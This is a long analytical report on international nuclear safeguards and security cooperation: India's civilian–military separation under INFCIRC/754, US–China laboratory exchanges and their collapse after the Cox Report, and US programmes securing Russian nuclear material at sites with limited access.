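India promised to keep its civilian facilities under safeguards "in perpetuity". The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), usually cited as INFCIRC/754, sets the rules for those safeguards. This item-specific agreement took effect on 11 May 2009 with no facilities on its list. The IAEA published the first additions that November.

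India decides which facilities to place under safeguards by its "sole determination", but inspections of a facility end only when India and the IAEA jointly agree that it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. The agreement as a whole lasts until safeguards have ended on every item or both parties agree to end it. In this respect, India's commitment is stronger than that of the five recognised nuclear powers, which can take facilities off their lists.

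A sentence in the preamble makes the commitment less certain by allowing India to take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop. Neither party defined these measures, which could be as harmless as drawing on a fuel reserve that the United States had promised to help India build. Critics feared that India would claim a right to withdraw reactors from inspection. The operative paragraphs give it no such right, and a preamble is a weak basis for overriding them, so the critics' reading is probably wrong in law. In a fuel crisis, though, India could still cite the sentence to defend a withdrawal politically.

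If India broke the agreement, the IAEA's board would first ask it to correct the breach. The board could then use the penalties in the agency's statute, which include cutting off assistance and reporting the case to the UN Security Council. Outsiders would see little of the evidence before then, because the IAEA may not publish most of what its inspectors learn. India's Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, is much narrower than the standard version. It mostly requires India to report exports and does not let inspectors search for undeclared activities.

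### The safety talks between the regulators

American and Indian nuclear regulators began working together long before the bargain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) began talks after an American delegation visited India in July 1994, according to AERB's *International Co-operation*. That October, AERB's chairman, A. Gopalakrishnan, took a team of engineers to American nuclear facilities.

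In 1995 the regulators chose three projects: improvements to existing plants, fire safety, and symptom-based emergency procedures, which let operators respond to readings such as falling pressure without first working out what has broken. Fire safety was urgent because a turbine fire at the Narora power station in March 1993 had burned through cables and left the plant without electricity for about 17 hours.

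The NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, spoke at a fire-safety conference in India in April 1998. India tested nuclear weapons the following month, and the safety contacts stopped. In *Perspectives on Nuclear Regulation and the Global Interest in Nuclear Energy*, NRC commissioner Peter Lyons (2006) attributes the halt to action by Congress. The sanctions were badly aimed, because they were meant to punish the weapons programme but also stopped engineers from discussing fires in power stations, where the danger had not changed.

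Bush and Atal Bihari Vajpayee, Singh's predecessor, agreed in November 2001 to restart the talks. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, did not arrive with his 15-member team until February 2003. Dawn's *US, India resume nuclear cooperation* (2003) reported that three of India's 14 reactors were more than 30 years old, and the regulators added licence renewal for old reactors to their topics. By March 2006 they had begun their seventh exchange and were also discussing earthquakes, severe accidents and the cracking of reactor vessels under sudden cooling. Two young Indian officials spent a year at the NRC learning how it uses risk estimates to make decisions. From 2007 the two sides ran the same test problems through their computer models and compared the results.

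The Americans expected to learn something too. Lyons told his hosts that the NRC might one day have to license heavy-water reactors, with which India had long experience. He also wanted to see BARC's experiments because they could help check American computer models. Meserve had already toured BARC, the laboratory that designs India's nuclear weapons, in 2003, three years before India declared which of its facilities were civilian. The American safety officials visited as guests and did not have an inspector's right to measure material.

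The exchanges continued in August 2025, when the regulators met near Washington to discuss advanced reactors, the long-term operation of old ones, and the use of AI in regulation (AERB 2025). The Americans also took the four Indian delegates to a research reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and shared the lessons of a recent incident there. This was a good sign, because regulators learn little from each other if they discuss only their successes.

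It is hard to say how much safer the talks have made Indian reactors, because the public accounts list visits and topics but seldom describe a change at a particular plant. The Convention on Nuclear Safety provides a slightly better record. India joined in 2005 and, before the 2008 review meeting, answered 143 written questions from other members about its first national report.

### Who regulates each side

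India's regulator is not fully independent of the organisation it regulates. The government created the regulatory board by executive order in 1983 and placed it under the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's chairman also heads the Department of Atomic Energy, which owns the power stations through a state company. In April 2003, K. Natwar Singh asked in the upper house of parliament whether the government would make the board autonomous instead of "a subservient body" of the department. The minister replied with a history of the American talks, and Singh told him this did not answer the question (Rajya Sabha, 2003). Gopalakrishnan became one of the best-known critics of the arrangement after he left the board's chairmanship.

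AERB also depends on BARC for expertise. The two bodies renewed a formal support agreement on 27 June 2025, and AERB describes BARC's help as continuous. Few other institutions in India could provide it, since a country with one nuclear establishment trains most of its nuclear experts there. A regulator can use an outside laboratory and still reach its own conclusions, but this is harder when the laboratory belongs to the same department as the reactors.

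In 2000 the government transferred supervision of BARC's facilities from the board to an internal safety council at BARC, so the weapons laboratory largely regulates itself. A foreign regulator has no independent Indian counterpart to talk to about that part of the programme.

However, safety regulation and IAEA inspections cover different sets of reactors. The board regulates all of India's power reactors, including the eight that the IAEA may not inspect, and it cleared the prototype breeder to start. American advice about cable fires can therefore reach power stations closed to inspectors through the board, without any American visiting them. A donor that wanted only to reduce the risk of an accident would welcome this.

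### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department removed BARC from the Entity List, its export blacklist, along with the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research, which designed the breeder, and Indian Rare Earths, a state mining company. India had not moved the weapons work out of BARC or opened BARC to inspection. The US removed BARC because its relations with India had improved, while China's weapons academy remained on the list.

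In December 2025 India passed the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, which lets private Indian companies take part in nuclear power, according to India's Press Information Bureau (PIB). The act also puts the regulator on a statutory footing, which should make it harder for a government to weaken the board quietly, though the board will still need experts from BARC. More important to foreign sellers, the act drops a provision of a 2010 liability law that let a plant's operator seek compensation from a supplier whose faulty equipment had caused an accident. That provision had put American companies off.

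So far India has had more success buying fuel than reactors. PIB reports that India and Australia have settled the arrangements for long-term uranium exports under IAEA safeguards. The American company Westinghouse has hoped for years to build reactors at Kovvada on India's east coast, but Punjab Kesari's *US industry delegation discusses private investment opportunities in India's nuclear sector* still calls the project "proposed" in 2026. NTPC, a state-owned power company, has signed confidentiality agreements with Russian and French reactor builders to explore projects, according to Nuclear Engineering International. India and Russia are also discussing a second site for Russian reactors, but none of these steps is a contract to build.

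### Is the line real?

Supporters of the bargain compare it with what existed before. Inspectors could visit four Indian power reactors in 2006 and can now visit 14, with no end date. The U.S. Department of State (2006) also stressed India's promise to open all future civilian reactors, and in testimony published in Scoop's *Hearing on U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, an official cited stricter Indian export controls. Supporters argue that India was never going to give up its weapons or open every site, so a partial arrangement was the best one available.

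Critics reply that India gave away little it wanted to keep. The Indian analyst Chari concluded that India had secured its interests "without conceding very much", and the Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* found that the plan largely matched India's position before the final talks. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a campaign group, objected to the precedent and said in its statement on the waiver that the suppliers had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty by rewarding a country that had never joined it. The legal charge is doubtful, since the treaty requires safeguards on exported material and the waiver keeps them. The complaint about fairness is stronger, because countries that gave up nuclear weapons had to open all their nuclear activities to get the same trade.

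Both sides are partly right, because the split separates nuclear material and buildings but barely separates people and institutions. Inspectors know which reactors they may enter, safeguards still apply to plutonium when it is moved, and India cannot withdraw a reactor from safeguards on its own. But one department still runs both programmes, and BARC both designs weapons and advises the civilian regulator. A foreign partner can therefore rely on the split to track a fuel shipment, but not to prevent shared ideas from reaching the weapons laboratory.

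India's freedom to decide which facilities count as civilian remains the weakest part of the arrangement. The government plans two more breeder reactors at Kalpakkam. In 2006 it promised to place all future civilian breeders under safeguards, but under its own criteria a facility inside a military complex cannot be civilian, and Kalpakkam already contains the prototype breeder, which is outside safeguards. India could therefore keep both new reactors outside safeguards without breaking any of its promises.

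## What did the United States achieve with China's civilian nuclear institutes?

China's civilian and military nuclear work is divided by institution, whereas India sorted its facilities in a published plan. In the 1990s, American scientists worked with the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy, which handles the technical part of China's relations with the IAEA. They also worked with China's weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, whose main site is at Mianyang in Sichuan province. The academy's work with the American laboratories ended in 1999, but the civilian institute resumed cooperation with them a few years later.

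The fullest account is by Hecker, who took Los Alamos's proposal for a joint programme with China to Washington when he was the laboratory's director. He still argues that it was the right policy. Several of the trip reports and memos he relies on are unpublished. Other accounts confirm the main events, but their claims about the results are more tentative.

### Safeguards training from 1984

When China joined the IAEA in 1984, its scientists had little experience of safeguards. That September Robert Keepin, a Los Alamos scientist and former IAEA deputy head for safeguards, travelled to China to arrange cooperation. The US Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons laboratories, then brought Chinese specialists over for courses and long visits.

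The visitors learned to run a national accounting system, the rules and records a government uses to track its nuclear material. They also learned nondestructive assay, which measures the uranium or plutonium in an object without altering it. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven, another American laboratory. Hecker credits them with laying the foundation of China's safeguards system and setting up the accounts at Qinshan and Daya Bay, then the country's only two nuclear power stations.

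The length of the stays probably mattered more than the number of people. In 1981 a Chinese vice premier asked the Los Alamos physicist Louis Rosen how to bring Chinese science up to Western standards. Rosen told him to send hundreds of young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year, so they would learn how foreign laboratories worked. Sun Zuxun, who led the safeguards group, had spent a year at the Los Alamos accelerator.

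Accounting skills alone did not make Chinese sites secure. In March 1994, ten years after the training began, Hecker toured the civilian institute with Sun as his host and found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent".

### "No mixing"

Contact with the weapons academy developed separately, mostly through Yang Fujia, the Shanghai physicist with hidden ties to the weapons programme. In June 1990 he arranged for five Americans to visit China's nuclear test site and several of the academy's own sites. Three of the visitors worked with American intelligence, and their hosts knew it. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) supports this part of Hecker's account and reports that Yang got American scientists and intelligence staff into nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. In February 1994 a delegation from the Chinese weapons programme asked to see the Nevada Test Site in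 return for the 1990 visit, but the Department of Energy refused.

In May 1994 Yang advised Hecker by fax that there should be "no mixing" of scientific and official roles. Hecker could deal directly with Hu Side, the academy's new director, if he came to China as a scientist, but he would have to go through the military commission that supervised the academy if he came as an official.

The advice reflected how the academy made decisions. Its director could approve foreign visits and joint work with foreign institutes and companies on his own, but the government had to decide if a foreign official took part. Scientists could therefore get into a Chinese weapons laboratory more easily than diplomats could, provided no diplomats came with them. Yang was distinguishing scientific contact from official contact, rather than civilian work from military work.

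Hecker and four Los Alamos colleagues spent the first week of October 1994 with the academy. He found its experimental facilities primitive, and some were hidden in the hills because China had once feared Soviet bombing. The academy appeared to regulate and inspect itself. Its managers proposed joint work on accelerators, lasers, computational physics, the behaviour of materials under shock waves, and the control of nuclear material.

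### Washington narrows the programme

The State Department had approved contacts between the laboratories in July 1994, but it soon mixed science with official business, which Yang had warned against. Besides being limited to nonproliferation and safeguards, the American scientists had to accept supervision by a group from six government bodies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Council. The Department of Energy also brought in more of its laboratories, and the Chinese brought in their civilian institute. Hecker thinks the American laboratories lost their close ties with the academy's weapons scientists as a result.

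Both his complaint and Washington's caution are understandable. Weapons designers need to know how materials behave under shock waves, because conventional explosives compress the core of a nuclear bomb. Cooperation on material accounting is much less likely to help them. Washington chose topics that would help China guard its plutonium without helping it design warheads, which left out most of what the academy wanted.

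In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), Nancy Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, describes a modest programme in which both sides contributed and no American money went to China. She names the weapons academy, not the civilian institute, as the main Chinese partner. American safeguards experts therefore dealt directly with people from the military side until 1999.

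One example is an August 1997 workshop in Beijing on export controls. Eighteen of the academy's scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to hear how American weapons scientists help their government decide which goods to control. China issued new nuclear export rules the same week, so the workshop cannot have shaped them, but it could help the people who had to apply them. The American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military part of China's nuclear industry.

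The Chinese kept some institutions closed. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of ground vibrations from mining that would help both countries tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's tests, declined. According to Prindle, it feared that the data would reveal the size of past explosions. The fear was reasonable, since anyone who knows how the local rock carries vibrations can estimate the size of an old test more accurately from its recordings.

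The main joint project was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the civilian institute near Beijing. It covered material protection, control and accounting, which means guarding, tracking and measuring nuclear material to prevent or detect losses. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, the nuclear material and the instruments to measure it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer display for doors and alarms, and accounting software. Chinese officials and nuclear managers could see the parts work as one system, with sensors to detect entry and accounts to show what material should be on the shelves.

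Scientists from the academy also took part. At the civilian institute, weapons scientists from both countries could work on real nuclear material without entering a weapons site. They were already discussing a prototype at a working facility. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was reorganising the agencies that oversaw the Chinese scientists. Hsu (1999), in *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control*, dates this process from the autumn of 1997. In 1998 the government split the military commission that supervised the academy into a military department and a civilian commission, and Prindle could not yet tell which agency would make the final decisions.

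### The Cox Report and its critics

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, an American warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and some information on six other American warheads. In October 1998 a House committee led by the Republican congressman Christopher Cox, which had been investigating satellite launches, began examining the matter.

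The committee completed its classified report in January 1999. According to Hecker, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use parts of it in its next long-range missiles. The committee also alleged that the academy had sent scientists and managers to the American laboratories to collect intelligence.

Admiral David Jeremiah led an expert panel that examined the damage for the director of central intelligence and reported in April 1999. Hecker gives its main findings:

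- China had obtained classified information by spying, including at least basic design information on several modern warheads.
- The information had probably sped up some Chinese work by showing which lines of development were worth following.
- China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones.
- The panel saw no sign that the stolen information had yet improved the weapons China had in service.

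Scholars at Stanford University criticized the Cox Report more harshly. They complained that readers could not tell how much China had learned from spies and how much from published work. They also thought that some important facts were wrong and several conclusions were unwarranted.

The Jeremiah panel confirmed the theft described in the Cox Report, but the committee's evidence linking it to the joint programme was weaker. The informant appeared in 1995, a year before the programme's first workshops and two years before its joint projects, so his evidence could not have come from either. Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1970s, so it could have come from those earlier contacts, or from somewhere else. Hecker says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

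The Livermore weapons laboratory also defended the programme. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) disputes the suggestion that the scientists met without supervision and points to "elaborate controls" from the start. Livermore was defending its own work, but Prindle had described the same supervision a year earlier, before the committee published anything.

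Such distinctions had little effect at the time. In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short. Hecker nevertheless calls Lee's security violations egregious.

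The Jeremiah panel had asked for a separate assessment of the contacts between laboratories, and noted that they could help with safety and nonproliferation. Hecker interprets this as advice to continue the contacts, which slightly overstates the request. He says the government, especially Congress, ignored that advice. American agencies discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government then broke off all relations with the Department of Energy's laboratories. The American nuclear regulator kept working with its Chinese counterpart, and one of its commissioners visited China in 2001.

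### China's two conditions

By late 2003 relations had improved, and Linton Brooks wrote on behalf of the Department of Energy to offer a new start. General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of Chinese warhead research and production, wanted the letter to state that the past cooperation had been "legal" and "mutually beneficial". Hu Side passed this request on to Hecker in January 2004.

Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept the word "legal" but not "beneficial", because after the Cox Report officials did not believe the United States had gained anything. He tried several times in 2005 and 2006, then told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it.

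Hu explained why Qian would not give way. Chinese newspapers had repeated the American accusations, and many readers believed them. The scientists who had built China's bombs and missiles found that their neighbours, and even some of their relatives, thought they had copied the work. The Chinese government held a gala and gave them medals. A letter from Washington saying that both countries had benefited would have helped restore their reputation, but it would also have embarrassed American officials, because it contradicted a congressional report that their own party had championed.

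The claim that both countries benefited was also fairly easy to defend. American scientists had toured Chinese weapons sites, and Prindle wrote in 1998 that the programme was giving the United States a unique understanding of China's nuclear complex.

Even agreement on the wording might not have restored the old programme. Hu said only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. Its managers wanted joint work in basic science, and Hu said openly that this would let China improve its science more cheaply. American critics feared that kind of benefit. In 2008 Barack Obama supported a return to laboratory exchanges, but his administration did not put Qian's two conditions in writing either.

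### What the civilian institutes delivered

Without an agreement on the conditions, the Department of Energy worked mainly with the civilian institute and the China Atomic Energy Authority, a government agency. The May 2005 workshop in Beijing was the first large event. Pregenzer (2011) reports in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* that the two sides also assessed the physical protection of two of the institute's facilities and built an outdoor sensor test field there.

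The cooperation next turned to the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The Americans worried about radioactive sources like those used in hospitals and factories to treat cancer or sterilise equipment. A terrorist could scatter the contents of such a source with ordinary explosives, though it could not cause a nuclear explosion. Hecker says his Chinese colleagues at first regarded nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and it took several visits and workshops to change their minds.

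The two countries then improved the protection of 11 facilities on eight sites near the Olympic venues and removed thousands of radioactive sources from 13 sites. The 11 facilities held sources totaling 7 million curies. Pregenzer counts seven upgraded sites, perhaps because she grouped them differently. Hecker gives part of the credit to Du Xiangwan, a former deputy head of the weapons academy, so this civilian project also drew on a military contact.

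*An Overview of the Cooperative Effort* describes American help with the Chinese government's inspections of nuclear material at civilian plants. The two countries also held workshops on how to make staff take security seriously. Peterson, Therios and colleagues (2015), who were officials and scientists from both countries, called the decade a success in *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, though they were judging their own programme.

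The largest result was a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Presidents Hu Jintao and Obama announced it in 2010, and their governments signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2011. Construction began in October 2013, and the centre opened on 18 March 2016. It has training facilities, laboratories and grounds for testing security equipment, which its designers based largely on those at Sandia. Official cooperation has broken down, although the U.S. Department of Energy lists the memorandum as active. Experts met at the centre unofficially in July 2026, according to NTI.

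Better security is harder to measure than the number of courses or buildings. In *China's Nuclear Security* (2016), the Harvard physicist Hui Zhang draws on interviews with Chinese specialists and agrees with Hecker that American cooperation helped China significantly. Zhang reports that since 2008 the Chinese authorities have required operators to plan for a specified type of attacker and look for weak points in their defences, and that the government has greatly increased unannounced inspections.

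He also found serious gaps. Each operator wrote its own description of the attackers it should prepare for, without a national standard. Chinese rules did not require realistic exercises in which a mock force attacks a working plant. At some uranium enrichment plants, guards had switched off the radiation detectors at the exits to keep them from wearing out, so a foreign partner could have supplied excellent detectors without improving security.

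Accounting was hardest at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. China tested a pilot plant of this kind in Gansu province in December 2010 and stopped after ten days. The operators could not account for a very high percentage of the material. A larger plant, which China began to prepare in 2015, would handle 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If about 1 per cent of that fuel is plutonium, and the operators can measure the plutonium to within about 1 per cent, the yearly uncertainty is:

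200 tonnes × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02 tonnes, or 20 kilograms

That is two and a half times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. An employee could take small amounts for a year without leaving a clear gap in the accounts, so the plant also needs cameras, detectors at every exit and checks on staff. American training could teach Chinese engineers to design such a system, but the Chinese government had to pay for it. Zhang warned that the pilot plant might not have enough money for qualified staff and good sensors.

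### Did the gains reach the weapons complex?

China's military sites hold most of its weapon-usable material and all of its nuclear weapons. If security improved only at the civilian sites, the United States had addressed the smaller part of the danger.

Hecker gives two answers, and the more cautious one fits his evidence better. In one passage he says that the Americans are "not sure" how much the defence complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it after the Cox Report. In another he says that the academy's facilities did benefit, through the civilian institute, and that the whole effort "greatly enhanced" security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The academy could have learned something from the civilian institute even if outsiders don't know how much. But Hecker cites no inspection, visit or Chinese document to show that security improved greatly or at every site.

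There are good reasons to expect that some lessons from the civilian exchanges spread to military facilities. Zhang (2014) notes in *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security* that staff from defence facilities attended the exchanges. The China Atomic Energy Authority controls both civilian and military stocks of nuclear material, so it can apply lessons from one to the other. Pregenzer expected many of the new centre's capabilities to suit military sites too. Analysts from the academy's Beijing institute also made up most of the Chinese side at a long series of Stanford workshops on nuclear risks, which Hecker helped to run after he left Los Alamos.

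General methods probably spread most easily from the civilian institutes to military sites. Someone who has learned to search a civilian store for weak points can do the same at a military one. As in Pakistan, however, a foreign adviser who has never seen the military store cannot suggest fixes for its particular faults. Zhang calls it reasonable to assume that good practices spread, but he expects the benefit to stay limited while the Americans do not know what problems the military sites have.

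He therefore wanted the two governments to restart the laboratory programme, starting with less sensitive subjects such as seals and remote monitoring for warhead stores, and perhaps moving on to visits to selected sites. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported the proposal 14 years after the case against Lee collapsed. The governments did not take it up, and in 2016 Zhang found that the defence laboratories had taken no formal part in the cooperation since the 1990s.

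### What Washington lost

With the break, the United States also lost one of its few views into the Chinese weapons programme. In the 1990s American scientists had visited the academy's laboratories, met its leading designers and heard what they planned to do once nuclear testing ended. Since the break, outsiders have had to follow the academy largely through its publications and other open sources. By Hecker's account, it now has about 23,000 staff, its own graduate school, and modern laser, X-ray and computing facilities. He says these match most of the American laboratories' facilities in type, though not always in performance.

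The visits taught the Americans a lot about the people and the equipment, but their hosts could still hide a warhead test from them. The academy carried out its October 1994 test in the same week that it was receiving Hecker in Mianyang, and he did not know.

Russia's weapons institutes, which had begun working with the academy in 1992, did not withdraw. In May 1993 a team from one of them travelled to Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors for experiments useful in weapons development. In June 2020 the academy's president sent medical supplies to the Russian institutes and wrote of continuing cooperation in an accompanying letter. Hecker concludes that the work goes on today. The public evidence is thin, but it suggests that Russian scientists worked with the academy on the science behind weapons, which the Americans had avoided, and gave less attention to guarding and accounting. After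 the American break, the academy still had a foreign partner, but not one whose main purpose was to secure Chinese plutonium.

American policy has since become more suspicious of the civilian side as well. In *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, Ford (2019), an assistant secretary of state, used civil nuclear cooperation as his example of a new policy of competition with Beijing. More recently, in a report called "Containment Breach", House committees accused the Department of Energy of failing to protect its research and of allowing joint work through which the Chinese Communist Party uses American-funded advances to strengthen China's armed forces.

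Hecker finds the committees' charge alarmingly similar to the Cox Report. He replies that China has already caught up in much of its technology, and that the United States should protect the fields where it still leads and concentrate on staying ahead. His reply does not settle whether a particular joint project helped the Chinese military, which would require checking each case. But the charge concerns research that advances technology, and it applies poorly to training in how to secure and account for nuclear material. In 1999, an accusation about stolen warhead designs ended that training along with the rest of the cooperation.

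## How did partners deal with closed military sites in Russia?

In the 1990s Russia let American engineers into some of its military sites and kept them out of some civilian ones. The United States offered the same sort of help it gave Chinese institutes, but on a far larger scale. Between 1992 and 2002 it committed $1.8 billion to guarding Russian nuclear, biological and chemical sites, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office. The two countries found several ways to work around closed nuclear sites. Similar methods worked much less well in biology, and Western experts never got into the main military laboratories.

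### Nuclear protection began at civilian institutes

The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material mainly by closely watching the people who handled it, who often worked in closed cities and faced severe penalties if they broke the rules. After 1991 the controls weakened while wages arrived late and organised crime grew, so employees had more reason to steal and less to fear. Many buildings had no modern equipment to detect theft. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) puts the Russian uranium and plutonium at risk at 603 tonnes, enough for almost 40,000 bombs.

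The US Department of Energy began working on the problem with the Russian government in 1993. The department's laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian sites, and in August 1994 they started installing equipment at the Kurchatov Institute, about 10 miles from the Kremlin. The institute had opened in 1943 as the first Soviet centre for nuclear weapons research, but by 1994 its work included reactors for the navy, icebreakers and spacecraft. It was probably an easier first partner because it answered directly to the government instead of to the Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran both the power industry and the warhead plants.

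The American teams usually began with cheap fixes. They bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and helped sites adopt a rule that nobody handles nuclear material alone. Later they added motion sensors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised records of the material. The Department of Energy wanted to cover as much material as its budget allowed, so it accepted lower standards than American sites follow. It designed the systems to stop a dishonest employee or a small group, and gave less attention to an armed attack.

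Sites could also reduce the number of buildings they had to guard. A physics institute at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, cut its buildings with weapon-usable material from 22 to 7, and another institute, Luch, cut its own from 28 to 4. Moving material to a new store could also avoid secrecy problems, because the store need not contain anything secret except the material. The Americans proposed central stores for some sites in the weapons complex so that they would not need to enter the old buildings. By early 2003 the two governments had agreed to this in principle for at least one site, but had not started building.

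Some Russian sites did not want to give up their nuclear material. Employees who worked with it received higher pay, extra holiday and earlier retirement. Managers at Luch, which was converting bomb-grade uranium into a safer form, told GAO that other sites were reluctant to send uranium there because those sites expected to receive more American money if they kept it.

### The navy asked for help

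In November 1993 thieves stole submarine fuel containing about 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium from a naval store in Murmansk. Russian investigators recovered it the following year. After the theft, the navy wanted better protection but did not want foreigners to learn much about its submarines.

The Kurchatov Institute became the go-between for the Russian navy and the American laboratories. Its engineers designed naval reactors, so the navy already trusted them with its secrets, and they had worked with the laboratories since 1994. The institute managed the projects under contract and adapted American methods to naval sites. This let the Americans help guard the fuel without knowing everything about it.

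The first large result was Site 49, a store inside a naval base near Murmansk. Between 1996 and 1999 the partners enlarged and strengthened it, and the Northern Fleet moved in its entire stock of fresh fuel, tens of tonnes, from poorly guarded places. The partners also added protection to the ships that carry reactor fuel. Nilsen (1999), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, describes the first of these ships, the PM-63, which had room for 1,400 spent fuel assemblies and around 480 fresh ones. The fresh fuel was the more attractive target for thieves because spent fuel is too radioactive to handle safely.

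By February 2001 American teams could enter every naval fuel building on their list, which they could not do at civilian sites.

| Type of Russian site, February 2001 | Buildings that needed better security | Buildings closed to American teams |
|---|---|---|
| Naval fuel | 36 | 0 |
| Civilian | 89 | 11 |
| Weapons complex | 127 | 93 |

In 1998 the Russian navy asked the US Department of Energy to help protect its nuclear warheads as well. By January 2003 the department had improved security at 33 of the 36 sites the navy had proposed. Most were places where crews fit warheads to missiles, load them onto submarines or transfer them between trains and trucks.

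The Russian defence ministry moved much more slowly with the US Defense Department. From 1997 the Americans delivered 123 kilometres of fencing for the ministry's warhead stores, which the ministry agreed to put up at its own expense. In spring 2002 the ministry reported that it had installed 42 kilometres, without saying where. It could not afford the installation, which cost about $1 million a kilometre, and the Pentagon would not pay for work at sites it could not visit. So most of the fencing was still in storage almost five years after the first delivery.

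American officials gave GAO two possible reasons for the difference in access. The navy may have found the Department of Energy's civilian specialists easier to admit than the ministry found the Pentagon's military staff. Russian law may also have treated the ministry's long-term stores as more sensitive than the navy's working sites. The navy had also asked for the Department of Energy's help and knew the department from the work on fuel. There is no way to separate these causes, but the navy and the ministry clearly did not follow a single policy on access.

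The defence ministry also changed its position and signed an access agreement in February 2003. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reports that by late 2006 the two American departments had improved 62 warhead sites, 12 of them through the Pentagon.

The United States also restricted the work. In January 2003 it barred most help to sites where crews handle warheads for training or deployment, because better security there might make Russia's forces more effective. Many of the Russian navy's sites were of this kind. The Department of Energy had already given these sites fences and guard towers, but it then cancelled plans for more complete systems.

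### Checking work without entering the building

American teams wanted to enter buildings to find out what material they held, design security systems, confirm that Russian contractors had installed them, and check later that guards were using them. Russian officials cited national security and state secrets laws in restricting access. In September 1999, the Department of Energy stopped signing new contracts at six weapons sites, including the four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads.

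In January 2000 the department wrote rules for working without full access. A Russian site could offer a combination of substitutes:

- photographs and videotapes of the area before and after the work;
- a visit by a single member of the American team;
- a written certificate from the site's director.

The two sides agreed on the combination of evidence in advance and wrote it into the contract. The Americans paid only after they received the evidence, so the site had a reason to supply it. A Russian photographer could also leave out of the picture anything secret that the site could not hide from a visitor.

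By January 2001 the Americans had entered only seven of the Russian navy's warhead sites. They looked at others from outside, by driving past, parking nearby or walking up to the fence, and then relied on photographs, later visits and the navy's written assurances. Access improved as the work went on, and two years later they had visited 24 of the 33 sites where they had paid for improvements.

Photographs are good evidence that security equipment has been installed, but poor evidence of what it protects. At Tomsk-7, a plutonium and uranium site in Siberia, an American team put new systems around material it had not identified. The department's own reviewers found that this material was of little use to a bomb-maker. At Sarov, the main weapons design laboratory, the Americans gave Russian staff equipment to install in buildings that the team could not enter. The reviewers judged that the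 risk of theft there remained high.

Photographs of installed equipment also cannot show whether people use it properly from day to day. When GAO's auditors toured nine Russian sites where the Americans did have access, they found problems at three. At one, the gate to the central store was left open and unguarded so that employees would not have to work the combination locks. At another, guards did not respond when the auditors set off the metal detectors. The third had received heavy containers that bolt to the floor, but some were empty and the material was still in the old ones.

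By January 2003, the department had tried video and photographs in place of a visit for only one part of the weapons complex, a section of a building at Snezhinsk, the second weapons laboratory. Under its earlier, looser policy, it had spent about $1 million on another building there that no American had ever entered.

In 2007, GAO reported that two of Russia's most secret plants had turned down even proposals that required less access. Both were involved in making warheads, and together they held hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material. Russian officials said they were not interested in cooperating there. According to the Stimson Center, Russia still has two enterprises that assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons.

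The share of material with at least some new protection rose from 32 per cent in early 2001 to 38 per cent two years later. By the end of 2006 the department counted about 300 tonnes as secured, including some material in other countries. This count was generous, because the department called a building secure once the cheap fixes were in place, and 51 of the 175 buildings on its list still lacked the full system. Even so, the programme had reached roughly half of the material in a country that had been aiming missiles at the United States fifteen years earlier.

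The work was unfinished when Russia and the United States sharply reduced it after Russia's first invasion of Ukraine in 2014. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) says outsiders now know little about security at the sites, including whether Russia has maintained what the Americans paid for.

### Andreeva Bay became a civilian site

Norway worried about contamination from the Russian navy's spent fuel rather than theft, since few thieves would try to carry such fuel away. The navy kept roughly 22,000 spent fuel assemblies from submarines at Andreeva Bay, a base on the Kola Peninsula about 60 kilometres from the Norwegian border. A storage pool began to leak in 1982, and the navy moved fuel into concrete tanks as a temporary measure. The fuel was still there two decades later, and water had got into the tanks. Sneve, Siegien-Iwaniuk and colleagues (2017), a group that included Norwegian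 and Russian officials, acknowledge that maintenance was poor for some years.

Outsiders had trouble finding out what the base contained. In 1996 the Russian security service arrested Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer, and accused him of treason for helping Bellona write a report on the Northern Fleet's nuclear waste. The courts took several years to clear him.

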